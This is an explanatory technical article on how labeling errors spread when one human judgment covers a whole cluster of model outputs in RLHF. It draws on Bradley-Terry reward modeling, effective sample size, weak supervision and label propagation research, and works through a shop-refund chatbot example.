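# How errors spread when one human label covers many model behaviors

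## Background: judging a group of outputs at once

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good result. People judge some of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model is then trained to score well on those predictions. Developers use RLHF to train chatbots, and researchers use it to teach simulated robots to move. Human judgments take time and money, so some researchers group similar outputs and ask for one judgment per group. This greatly reduces the labor, but a mistaken judgment then applies to every output in the group. How much that matters depends on how training uses the labels.

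### From a judgment to a trained model

In this field, a policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing outputs or actions. A reward model is a separate model that learns from human judgments to score each output.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set up the training loop that most later work follows. Its policies played Atari games and moved simulated robots. A person watched two clips of a policy's behavior, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better one. A reward model adjusted its scores to fit these choices, the policy trained to earn higher scores, and the person then compared new clips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did, and the reward model scored the rest.

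Chatbot training works in much the same way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models in three steps. First, about 40 contractors supplied example answers, and the policy learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned from the rankings. In the last step, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts, and only the reward model scored the answers.

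Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the update in that last step as a direction multiplied by a number. The direction is the change to the policy's parameters that makes a given output more likely, and the number measures how good the output was, typically relative to the average. Outputs that score above average therefore become more common and the others become rarer, while a penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from a frozen copy of its starting point. Human judgments reach the policy only through the scores. If the reward model has learned to overrate some type of answer, the policy will produce more of it, with no person checking the scores before the update.

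### The Bradley-Terry formula

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues found easier for people to give, in some domains, than absolute scores. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one output to the other. If output A has score r_A and output B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

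The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how often the stronger player wins.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the human choices. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, and training reduces the total loss. Suppose the model scores A two points above B. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.13 and the scores hardly change. If the person chose B, the loss is 2.13 and the gradient on the scores is about seven times as large. A wrong label therefore has the largest effect where the model was confidently right.

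The formula has no term for where a comparison came from, so a thousand comparisons by a thousand careful people count the same as a thousand copies of one hasty decision.

### Clusters, and the pairs they produce

A cluster is a group of outputs that an algorithm or a person put together because they look alike. For text, the usual first step is to compute an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. A common algorithm, k-means, then picks k center points, assigns each text to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

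Clustering model outputs is common practice. *TaP* (2025) collected 65 chatbot answers to every prompt, used k-means to sort them into five clusters, and kept one answer from each. Comparing every pair of the original answers would have taken 2,080 comparisons per prompt. *TraceDance* (2026) sorted short descriptions of 20,000 sessions with AI agents into 20 clusters. Neither paper applied one human label to a whole cluster, so clustering errors did limited damage.

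With group-level feedback, one human judgment applies to every member of the group. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) had people rank clusters of robot states, then treated every state in the better cluster as preferable to every state in the worse one. Comparing two groups of 50 yields 50 × 50 = 2,500 training pairs from one decision, and ranking 20 such groups yields 475,000.

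Those pairs carry far less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls these pairs "very correlated". When the researchers shuffled them into one dataset as separate observations, the reward model overfit after a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt together instead. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem with whole groups in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When they used every cross-group pair, the policies often got stuck in mediocre solutions, so they sampled only as many pairs as the larger group has members, which means 50 pairs for two groups of 50.

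A simpler version doesn't use pairs. In *Scaling up instance annotation via label propagation* (2021), annotators checked computer-drawn outlines of objects in images by looking at a random sample from each cluster of outlines. The program accepted the whole cluster if enough of the sample was right and rejected it if enough was wrong. Otherwise, it split the cluster into smaller ones for annotators to check.

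### An example with 1,000 responses

Imagine a shop that gives refunds for the first 30 days after a purchase and only store credit for the next 30. A customer writes to the shop's chatbot: "I bought these shoes five weeks ago and haven't worn them. Can I return them?" The right answer is yes, for store credit. The developers sample 1,000 responses to this message, an algorithm sorts them into 20 clusters of 50, and a person labels each cluster good or bad. That label then applies to every response in the cluster. The developers can train a reward model to predict these labels directly, or train it on pairs of one good and one bad response.

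How well this can work depends on purity, the share of a cluster's members whose correct label is the cluster's most common correct label. For a whole set of clusters, purity is the sum of these majorities divided by the total number of items. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* gives an example with 17 items in three clusters, where majorities of 5, 4 and 3 give a purity of 12/17, or about 0.71. When each cluster gets one label, purity is the largest share of items that even a person who never makes a mistake can label correctly.

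The labels can go wrong in three ways. The simplest is that the person misjudges the group. Suppose 50 responses promise a full refund in warm, fluent prose, and the person misremembers the refund rule and labels the cluster good. All 50 labels are then wrong, even though the cluster is perfect, with a purity of 1.

A sensible judgment can also mislabel some outputs when the group mixes good and bad ones. Suppose fifty responses open with the same cheerful line about returning shoes, but forty then offer store credit, which is good, and ten offer a refund, which is bad. The group's purity is 0.8 and "good" is the best single label for it, but that label is wrong for the ten responses that offer a refund.

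Clusters like that are a real worry because embeddings respond strongly to wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a similarity check from a working system and found that an instruction to withhold a study drug and an instruction to administer it scored 0.96 on a scale where identical texts score 1. The check let through all 56 changes of meaning that Frias tried. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a case where negating a long sentence left it closer to the original (0.98) than a harmless rewording did (0.96). This happens mostly because people can reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. When Frias held the amount of shared wording constant, the two best embedding configurations could tell reversals from paraphrases fairly well. The test sets were small, with ten pairs per condition,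 so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

The remaining source of error is a single output in the wrong group. A boundary case is an output near the edge of a cluster, where the correct label may differ from the cluster's label. Suppose a cluster contains 50 responses, 49 of which refuse any return, and the person rightly labels the cluster bad. The fiftieth apologizes at length that the refund period is over, then offers store credit in its last few words. This answer is correct, but the algorithm grouped it with the refusals because most of it reads like one. Someone could fix the error by moving that response to a neighboring cluster, which some interfaces for judging groups allow. The ten refund offers in the mixed cluster are harder to fix because they may be spread all through it.

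These mistakes produce quite different training pairs. Ranking the mixed cluster above the refusals gives 2,500 pairs, of which 1,960 are right, 10 are backwards, and 530 rank one response above another that is equally good or equally bad. Ranking the misjudged refund cluster above a pure cluster of store-credit answers also gives 2,500 pairs, but all of them are backwards.

Clustering software can also err by splitting responses with the same meaning into separate clusters. This adds a judgment but doesn't cause any wrong labels. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy, and most of the errors were needless splits. Long, hedged chatbot responses are probably harder to group. Splitting on purpose helps only up to a point. Purity reaches 1 when every response has its own cluster,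 but the person then has to judge all 1,000 responses.

### Independent, shared and systematic errors

Suppose the person labels all 1,000 responses one by one and makes a mistake 5% of the time. That makes about 50 wrong labels, or two or three per cluster. If the errors are independent, finding one gives no evidence about whether any other label is wrong.

A shared error is one mistake that makes many labels wrong. If a labeler mislabels one pure cluster, 50 labels are again wrong, the same 5% of the data, but they are all in that cluster. The next section explains how this affects the reward model.

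A systematic error depends on a feature of the output, such as its format or wording. Someone who mistakenly believes that the shop gives refunds for 60 days will approve every such promise, so judging responses one at a time does not prevent this error. Shared errors need not be systematic. For example, a software fault might flip the labels on a random batch of 50 responses, causing a shared error that doesn't depend on any feature of the responses. But because the outputs in a cluster look alike, a wrong label on a cluster is nearly always tied to some feature that the reward model can detect and learn to reward.

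Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, draw on survey research to make a related division. They treat the error in a label as the sum of the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. An imagined annotator who lacks medical knowledge rejects a true claim about vitamin D both times it comes up. The same annotator judges a claim about Venus correctly the first time and incorrectly the next, and only the Venus error behaves like an independent one.

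Standard reward-model training makes some allowance for such slips. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers any given comparison at random, which caps the predicted probability of a choice at 95%. This assumption treats each comparison separately, so it cannot represent 2,500 comparisons that all went wrong for the same reason.

### The price of human time

People accept these risks because judging outputs one at a time takes money and time. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single piece of human preference data costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. The time per judgment varies even more than the price. The contractors who compared robot and game clips needed three to five seconds each, so 1,000 comparisons would take them roughly an hour. Workers who marked errors in long written answers for *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards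 for Language Model Training* (2023) needed about six minutes per question, and at that rate 1,000 responses would take 100 hours. If those responses were grouped into twenty clusters, a person should still read several from each before judging it, but reading five from each would take only ten hours.

AI judges are cheaper still, at under a cent per judgment by Lambert's figures. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. This means an AI judge's errors tend to be systematic, so switching to one does not solve the problem.

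How much labor grouping saves depends on the data. *Anomaly Clustering* (2021) explains that grouping cuts the number of labels needed from the number of items to the number of clusters, provided that purity is high. On pictures of objects with various defects, its method could cut the number of labels by 53% while keeping purity at 95%. For 1,000 responses, a cut of that size would leave about 470 clusters to judge. Getting down to 20 clusters would require either outputs that fall into much cleaner groups or a tolerance for more wrong labels.

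## Theory: why shared errors do not average out

A reward model can learn well from labels that are often wrong, provided the errors are independent. It gives similar outputs similar scores, so a few wrong labels among many right ones have little effect. But when one judgment covers a whole cluster, a mistake mislabels every output in it, leaving no correct labels in the cluster to offset the error. The shop chatbot, with its 1,000 responses in 20 clusters of 50, illustrates most of the mathematics.

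### The same average, a wider spread

Suppose the labeler gets 10% of judgments wrong and every cluster is pure. Labeling the responses one at a time gives 100 wrong labels on average. Labeling the clusters gives the same average, because about two of the 20 judgments are wrong and each wrong judgment mislabels 50 responses.

The two methods differ in how much the number of mistakes varies. For n independent judgments with error rate e, the number of mistakes has a standard deviation of √(n × e × (1 − e)). For 1,000 judgments, this is √90, or about 9.5, so the total will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. For 20 cluster judgments, it is about 1.34 clusters, or 67 labels. Someone who labels by cluster has a 12% chance of making no mistakes and a 13% chance of getting 200 or more labels wrong.

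Where the wrong labels fall matters more than how many there are. When each response is labeled individually, a typical cluster has five wrong labels and 45 right ones, and the reward model's score for that kind of response mostly reflects the 45. The chance that most labels in a given cluster are wrong is below one in a trillion with individual labeling, but one in ten when a single label covers the whole cluster.

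Shared errors do harm when they fall on *similar* outputs. A software fault that flipped every label in two of 20 random batches would also produce 100 wrong labels from only two causes, but they would be spread over all 20 kinds of response, about five in each, and the correct labels would outnumber them.

### Effective sample size

Many real cases lie between fully independent and fully shared errors. A tired labeler might judge responses separately but carry an impression over from one to the next. The correlation r between two errors in the same cluster measures how much they are shared. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they always occur together.

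Let s² be the variance of a single label's error. The total error in a cluster of m labels has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to r × s²:

variance of one cluster's total = m s² + m(m − 1) r s² = m s² [1 + (m − 1)r]

If errors in different clusters are independent, the variances of the n/m clusters add up to n s² [1 + (m − 1)r]. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the overall error rate, s² [1 + (m − 1)r] / n. For k independent labels, that variance would be s²/k. The effective sample size is the k that makes the two equal:

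effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Survey researchers use this formula because people in the same household or town tend to give similar answers. In the shop example, the effective sample size is 1,000 when r = 0 and 20 when r = 1. A correlation of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of 169 independent labels, and even 0.02 cuts the 1,000 roughly in half. Sampling more responses from the same 20 clusters helps little, because the effective sample size can never exceed 20/r. When each cluster gets one label, even 10,000 responses are equivalent to 20 independent judgments.

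The formula measures only how much the error rate would vary if someone repeated the labeling. It gives 20 for the random batches as well, although their errors do much less damage. It also does not capture any mistake that affects every cluster, such as a labeler's mistaken belief that the shop gives refunds for 60 days.

### Adding impurity

Now suppose that each cluster has a purity of 90%, with 45 responses of one kind and five of the other. A correct judgment mislabels the five, while a mistaken one mislabels the 45 and gets the five right by accident. The share of wrong labels is

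0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

or 180 of the 1,000 labels. Half of these come from human error and half from impurity. Beyond some point, better clusters are therefore worth more than better judgment. Label-propagation researchers have studied when high purity is guaranteed, which the next section covers.

The effective sample size rises from 20 to about 51 even though the labels are worse, because the errors of the 45 and the five now partly offset each other in the total. They don't offset at all for the reward model. If the five are refund promises among store-credit answers, the reward model can still learn that refund promises are bad, provided that enough of them are in other clusters that the labeler marked as bad.

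### Random flips shrink a preference, and a flipped cluster reverses it

Comparisons follow a similar pattern. Let p be the probability that a person prefers response A to response B, and suppose that each recorded choice flips with probability e, independently of the others. The data then show A winning with probability

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). Random flips pull every preference toward 50% by the same factor, and the better response stays ahead while e is below one half. A lead of two points on the Bradley-Terry scale means the better response is chosen 88% of the time. Flipping 10% of the choices lowers that share to 80%, a lead of 1.4 points, and flipping 30% lowers it to 65%, a lead of 0.6 points. When half the choices are flipped, the labels carry no information, and above that rate the order reverses.

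Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that a model trained on such data learns exactly these shrunken probabilities. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study a version of DPO that corrects for the flips. They prove a bound on the policy's error that grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the flips are independent and their rate is known, making up for them therefore takes about 1.6 times as much data at a 10% flip rate, 6 times at 30%, and 100 times at 45%.

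Smaller margins are often harmless. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several responses. But in reinforcement learning, where a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, smaller margins weaken the training, much as a heavier penalty would.

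The flip formula covers one pair at a time, but a reward model has to fit every pair using one score per response. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows how this can go wrong even without shared labels. In its example, response A is best, then B, then C, but people notice some differences more easily than others. They choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%. Every majority is right, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B above A because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Independent errors are safest when they are about equally common on every pair.

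If a labeler misjudges 10% of cluster comparisons, the formula still holds for the average over many hypothetical labelers, but developers train on only one labeling. Within the misjudged region of that labeling, every choice is flipped, so e is 1 and the formula gives p′ = 1 − p, which reverses the order of the responses there.

More copies then raise the model's confidence in the reversed order. When all the comparisons between two clusters agree, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the score gap widens, so the gap grows until something else stops it, such as a penalty on large scores or an early end to training. Suppose training adds a penalty equal to half the square of the gap. One backward comparison then produces a gap of 0.4 points, and the reward model gives the worse response a 60% chance of winning. Fifty copies widen the gap to 2.8 points and raise that chance to 94%. The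 2,500 pairs from one comparison of two clusters produce a gap of 6 points and a 99.8% chance. If the labeler had judged those 2,500 pairs independently, with a 10% error rate, the model would have given the better response a chance of about 90%.

Copying also makes the mistake harder to find. Liang and colleagues' method discards the comparisons with the highest loss, since a wrong label usually conflicts with the model's prediction. A single flipped label in a cluster stands out, but if every label in the cluster is flipped, the labels agree with each other and the model soon learns to predict them, so their loss is low.

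### Errors that cancel

Some shared errors do no harm. Preference training uses only differences between scores, so an error that raises both sides of a comparison by the same amount c disappears:

(r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the proposition that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. Suppose the labeler likes a polite customer and overrates every response to that customer by one point. A reward model trained on comparisons among those responses won't learn the error.

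When comparing clusters, an error cancels only if it affects both sides equally. If a labeler gives every warm response a bonus, comparing two warm clusters cancels the bonus, but comparing a warm cluster with a curt one does not. Xing shows that Bradley-Terry scores can fit this kind of bias perfectly by including the bonus in the score. If a warm refund promise is one point worse than a curt offer of store credit and the bonus is 1.5 points, the refund promise scores half a point higher. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind makes the estimate of the biased score more precise but does not remove the bias.

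Errors also fail to cancel when developers train a reward model directly on "good" and "bad" labels, because there is no second response to subtract. The same is true when they use scores to compare responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each. They used reward models to pick the best 30% of all the responses, then shifted every score for a prompt by the same amount, the average score of some other responses to that prompt, and picked again. The shift could not change the order of responses within a prompt, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses. For all six main reward models, the new selection was worse, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

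Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses to different prompts, because the differences in quality are larger on average and annotators should make fewer mistakes. But an error that affects all the responses to one prompt cancels only if both responses in the pair answer that prompt.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The most developed theory of shared labeling errors comes from weak supervision, which trains models on many cheap, imperfect labels. These labels come from labeling functions, rules or programs that vote on an item's label or abstain. *Language Models in the Loop* (Smith, Fries and colleagues, 2022) describes a labeling function for detecting spam comments that asks a language model whether a comment tells the reader to do something. The function votes for spam if the answer is yes and otherwise abstains, because plenty of spam makes no such request.

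The developer runs all the functions on unlabeled data, which produces a table of votes with a row for each item and a column for each function. A statistical model called a label model then estimates how accurate each function is and turns each row of votes into a probability for each possible label. Another model trains on those probabilities and can learn to label items on which every function abstained.

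*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) estimates accuracy without any correct labels by using groups of three functions. Votes and true labels are +1 for good and −1 for bad, and a is the average of a function's vote times the true label. A function that is right 90% of the time has a = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If two functions make independent errors, the average product of their votes is a₁ × a₂, because the true label appears in both a₁ and a₂, and its square is always 1. The developer can observe this average because it is the share of items on which the two functions agree, minus the share on which they disagree.

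Suppose that three functions vote on every shop response, and that their accuracies, unknown to the developer, are 90%, 80% and 70%. Their values of a are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first and second functions agree on 74% of responses, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. This gives three equations:

a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.32, a₂a₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8 and the first function's accuracy is 90%. The other two follow in the same way. (The equations leave the signs open, so the method also assumes that the functions are better than chance on average.)

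The label model can now weight the votes by accuracy. If good and bad responses are equally common, a vote from the 90% function multiplies the odds in favor of its label by 9, one from the 80% function by 4, and one from the 70% function by about 2.3. When the first function votes "good" and the other two vote "bad", the odds of good to bad are 9 to 9.3, almost a tie.

### When two functions are copies

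Now replace the 80% function with a copy of the 70% function. The copies agree with each other on every response, and each agrees with the 90% function on 66% of them. If the label model still assumes independent errors, the equations become

a₁a₂ = 0.32, a₁a₃ = 0.32, a₂a₃ = 1

The solution is a₁ = 0.32 and a₂ = a₃ = 1. The label model estimates that the best function is right 66% of the time and that the two copies are never wrong. Its labels therefore match those of the copies, and 30% of them are wrong, three times the error rate of the best function alone.

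Knowing the true accuracies would not prevent this kind of mistake. If three copies of the 70% function are treated as separate evidence, they multiply the odds by 12.7, which outweighs the factor of 9 from the 90% function. The right factor for all three copies together is 2.3.

In *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017), Bach, He and colleagues describe a project where almost every rule about the words in a sentence had a partner that checked the words' dictionary forms. The two forms were often identical, and performance dropped significantly. In an experiment with a system for finding chemicals that cause diseases, they added copies of a function that voted at random. As the number of copies grew, the label model that assumed independence estimated ever higher accuracy for the random votes. Smith and colleagues note that written rules may share biases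 more systematically than human annotators do.

One remedy is to use the votes to learn which functions depend on each other. Accurate functions often agree because they are usually right, but copies agree more often than their accuracy can explain, and this excess is visible when there are enough other functions for comparison. Bach and colleagues predict each function's votes from the others' votes, averaging over the unknown true label. A penalty sets the weight of each possible dependency to zero unless the votes strongly support it. Across three text tasks, modeling the dependencies raised the final model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, by an average of 1.5 points. The largest gain, 2.6 points, came from a task with 233 functions, many of which looked up the same branches of a disease catalogue.

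*Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (Varma, Sala and colleagues, 2019) uses the inverse covariance matrix to find dependencies between functions. This matrix shows which functions still vary together after accounting for all the others. The true label influences every function, so at first they all appear connected. An algorithm can separate out that influence because it has a simple mathematical form, which leaves a mostly empty table of direct dependencies. In a task with X-rays of bone tumors, the method found two groups of three functions among 17, one relying on the sharpness of the tumor's edge and the other on its shape. Modeling these groups raised the F1 score from 67.3 to 72.0. The method's guarantees require many functions, each with few dependencies. Developers who have the functions' source code can also check it for shared inputs, as *A Survey on Programmatic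 Weak Supervision* (2022) describes.

### What carries over to group-level feedback

Research on weak supervision mostly deals with errors that several sources share on one item. In group-level feedback, the errors are shared across many items and come from one source. Fu and colleagues' method allows for links between items, such as neighboring frames of a video, but it links the frames' true labels, and each frame still has its own votes.

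The effective sample size formula also applies when several judges rate the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. Training a reward model on 2,500 copied comparisons as if they were separate evidence is the same double-counting error as fitting a label model to copied functions as if they were separate sources.

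Estimating accuracy from agreement does not carry over, because an output that has only one judgment offers no agreement to measure. Three people could judge every cluster, which would supply the three votes. But with 20 clusters, an average product of 0.48 would have a standard error of about 0.2, too large to say much about anyone's accuracy. If all three people misremembered the refund rule, they would look like excellent labelers. (Researchers have also trained reward models with weak supervision, which is a separate use of these methods.)

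Group-level feedback is the easier case in one respect, because developers know which labels came from the same judgment. They can record this and give each label in a cluster of 50 a weight of 1/50. The weighting corrects the false confidence, but a wrong label still trains the model in the wrong direction. Kohli found something similar with the nine models. Standard methods of reweighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel had lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

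### How errors compound

A shared error compounds when later steps increase its effect. Copying one wrong judgment produces many wrong labels. Treating those labels as independent evidence then creates false confidence, which widens the gap between the wrong scores and the right ones. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), reward models memorize wrong patterns in noisy preferences, and policy training then amplifies those patterns.

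Chowdhury and colleagues use a standard formula that shows how strong the effect can be. When training balances higher scores against a penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point, the ideal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger β means a stronger penalty.

Suppose 5% of the starting policy's responses promise a refund, and a labeler wrongly approved them. Suppose also that all other responses have equal scores and β is 1. If the reward model learned from one backward comparison, with a gap of 0.4 points, refund promises would rise to 7% of responses. They would rise to nearly half with the 2.8-point gap from 50 copies, and to 96% with the 6-point gap from 2,500 pairs. If the labeler had instead judged each of the 2,500 pairs independently, with a 10% error rate, refund promises would fall below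 1%. A stronger penalty would reduce all these changes.

The opposite mistake usually does less harm. If the labeler wrongly rejects a good cluster that makes up 5% of responses, the policy stops producing those responses and gives other good ones instead. The harm is serious only if the rejected cluster contained most of the good answers, or the best ones.

If the developers keep using the old reward model, nobody will correct the error. If they collect new judgments on the new policy's responses, most of the clusters will contain refund promises. A labeler who made a careless mistake the first time will have many chances to notice it, but one who still misremembers the refund rule will approve nearly everything the chatbot writes.

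## Label propagation research on purity and boundary cases

Label propagation spreads a few known labels to unlabeled items according to how similar the items are. Group-level feedback is a blunt version of it that applies one label at full strength to every member of a cluster and to nothing outside it. Researchers have studied label propagation since 2002, and their proofs and experiments help show when one label can safely cover many similar items. The experiments in this section, which date from 2020 to 2023, classify images, short texts and network nodes, and none of them trains a reward model.

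### The algorithm on a chain of five responses

Xiaojin Zhu and Zoubin Ghahramani published the standard algorithm in 2002. Zhu (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs*, describes it as a process on a graph, where each item is a point and the link between two items has a larger weight if they are more similar. A common choice of weight is e^(−distance²/α²), where the researcher sets α. Two items at distance α then get a weight of 0.37, and at twice that distance the weight is only 0.02. Let a score of 1 mean "good" and 0 mean "bad", with anything above one half counting as good. The algorithm has three steps:

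1. Replace each item's score with the weighted average of its neighbors' scores.
2. Reset the items that people labeled to the labels they were given.
3. Repeat until the scores stop changing.

The second step is called clamping. Without it, the original labels would fade as the averaging went on.

Suppose five responses to the shop's customer form a chain from A to E. Each response resembles only the ones next to it, and every link has a weight of 1. A and B correctly offer store credit, while C, D and E wrongly promise a refund. A person has labeled A as good and both D and E as bad. The unlabeled responses, B and C, start at 0.5.

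In the first round, B becomes the average of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75, and C becomes the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25. In the second round, B becomes 0.625 and C becomes 0.375, and the scores settle at 2/3 and 1/3. The boundary between good and bad correctly falls between B and C. The table compares this result with two runs in which one of the person's labels is wrong.

| Labels given | A | B | C | D | E | Boundary |
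|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | between B and C |
| D wrongly labeled good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | between D and E |
| A wrongly labeled bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The wrong label on D also turns C from bad to good and moves the boundary two places. The labels on both sides of B and C now agree, so their scores rise to 1 and the result looks more certain than it did with correct labels. E sits next to D and has the right label, but clamping keeps E's label from changing D's. If A is mislabeled instead, B changes with it and no good responses remain, because A was the only labeled response that offered store credit.

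Correct labels can also produce errors if the links are misleading. Suppose B offers store credit but opens with a long passage about refunds, so the weight of its link to A is only 0.1. B's score drops to 0.17, and B is labeled bad. If the weak link is instead between B and C, where the meaning changes, B rises to 0.92 and C falls to 0.08. Zhu explains that the algorithm tends to place boundaries in the gaps between dense groups of items. This helps only if the gaps match the distinction people care about.

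### A bound on how errors grow with distance

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2022), in *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision*, prove a limit on the errors of propagated labels. They group the unlabeled items by the number of links to the nearest labeled item. Let E_k be the average error of the items k links away, where an item's error is the gap between its score and its correct label. Three totals of link weights matter for each group:

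- s_k, for links between items in the group and any items with a different correct label
- C_in(k), for links back toward the labeled items
- C_out(k), for links leading further away

Let c_k = s_k / C_in(k) and γ_k = C_out(k) / C_in(k). Each group then contributes

d_k = c_k + γ_k c_(k+1) + γ_k γ_(k+1) c_(k+2) + …

and E_k is at most a constant times d_1 + d_2 + … + d_k. The errors all originate in links that join items with different correct labels. If there are no such links, the bound is zero and every item within reach of a label gets the right one. Otherwise, the bound grows with distance from the labeled items, and it grows faster when more of the links lead outward than back.

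In the chain with correct labels, B and C are both one link from a labeled response. The link between them crosses the true boundary and counts once from each end, so s_1 is 2. C_in(1) is also 2, from the links A–B and C–D. The bound is therefore 1, which is uninformative because an error can't exceed 1. The actual average error is 0.33. If the link between B and C has a weight of 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1 and the actual average error to 0.08. The theorem is informative when similar items nearly always have the same correct label.

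The proof assumes that errors are spread fairly evenly within each group and that the starting labels are all correct. An intermediate step that doesn't use the second assumption includes a term proportional to the average error of the starting labels, which Pukdee and colleagues then set to zero. If errors are evenly spread, this term doesn't shrink with distance. In the chain with the weak link between B and C, mislabeling A raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.6 and the actual average error from 0.08 to 0.5.

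### Why propagation sometimes removes errors

Other research finds that propagation makes labels more accurate. In *Resurrecting Label Propagation for Graphs with Heterophily and Label Noise* ("heterophily" means that linked items often have different labels), Cheng, Li and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem about one round of averaging. They assume that every item has a label of 0 or 1, which is independently wrong with probability e. An item's new score combines its own label with the average label of its d neighbors.

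Before averaging, the expected squared error is e. If all the neighbors have the same correct label as the item, and the new score relies almost entirely on them, the expected squared error becomes about

e² + e(1 − e)/d

The first term arises because wrong labels pull the average toward the other class. When 10% of labels are wrong, a good item gets an average score of 0.9 instead of 1, which still counts as good. The second term arises because an item may by chance have several mislabeled neighbors. This term shrinks as the number of neighbors grows. At a 10% error rate, the expected squared error with one neighbor is 0.1, which is no improvement. It falls to 0.019 with ten neighbors and 0.012 with 49.

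Whether propagation spreads errors, as in the chain, or removes them, as in this theorem, depends on the number of *independent* judgments near an item. When there are many, the correct ones outvote the wrong ones. The store-credit part of the chain has only one, so if it is wrong, no nearby judgment can correct it.

Under group-level feedback, each response in a cluster of 50 has 49 labeled neighbors, but all 49 labels come from one judgment. Cheng and colleagues' proof treats the neighbors' errors as independent. If they are copies of one error, d is effectively 1 and the expected squared error goes back to e. If they are partly shared, d becomes the neighbors' effective sample size. Running label propagation over the cluster labels would therefore leave most labels in a misjudged cluster unchanged. It could correct the label of a single response that the clustering algorithm misplaced,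 if most of that response's nearest neighbors are in the right cluster.

Averaging can also harm boundary cases. Let p be the chance that a neighbor has the same correct label as the item. The chance that the neighbor's recorded label is wrong for the item is then

pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.1, this chance is 18%, the same as the share of wrong labels in the earlier example of clusters with 90% purity. But if only 40% of an item's neighbors share its correct label, the chance is 58%, and averaging will probably give the item the wrong label. This can happen even if a person labeled the item correctly. The response that refuses a refund at length and offers store credit in its last few words is at risk because nearly all its neighbors are plain refusals.

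### Guarantees for labeling whole clusters

Theorists have also studied procedures that give every item in a cluster the same label. In *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (2008), Sanjoy Dasgupta and Daniel Hsu start with a tree that divides the whole dataset into smaller and smaller clusters, down to single items. A person labels randomly chosen items, and the algorithm uses those labels to estimate the mix in each cluster. When a cluster looks mixed and its parts look purer, the algorithm replaces it with the parts. At the end, the algorithm gives every item the most common label found in its cluster.

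Suppose the tree can be cut into m clusters so that giving each cluster its majority label mislabels only a share η of the items. Dasgupta and Hsu prove that their algorithm, without knowing this cut in advance, will with high probability reach an error rate within a small multiple of η. The number of labels it needs grows roughly in proportion to m/η, with further factors for the depth of the tree. Choosing items at random is essential, because a person who reads only the most typical members of a cluster will overestimate its purity.

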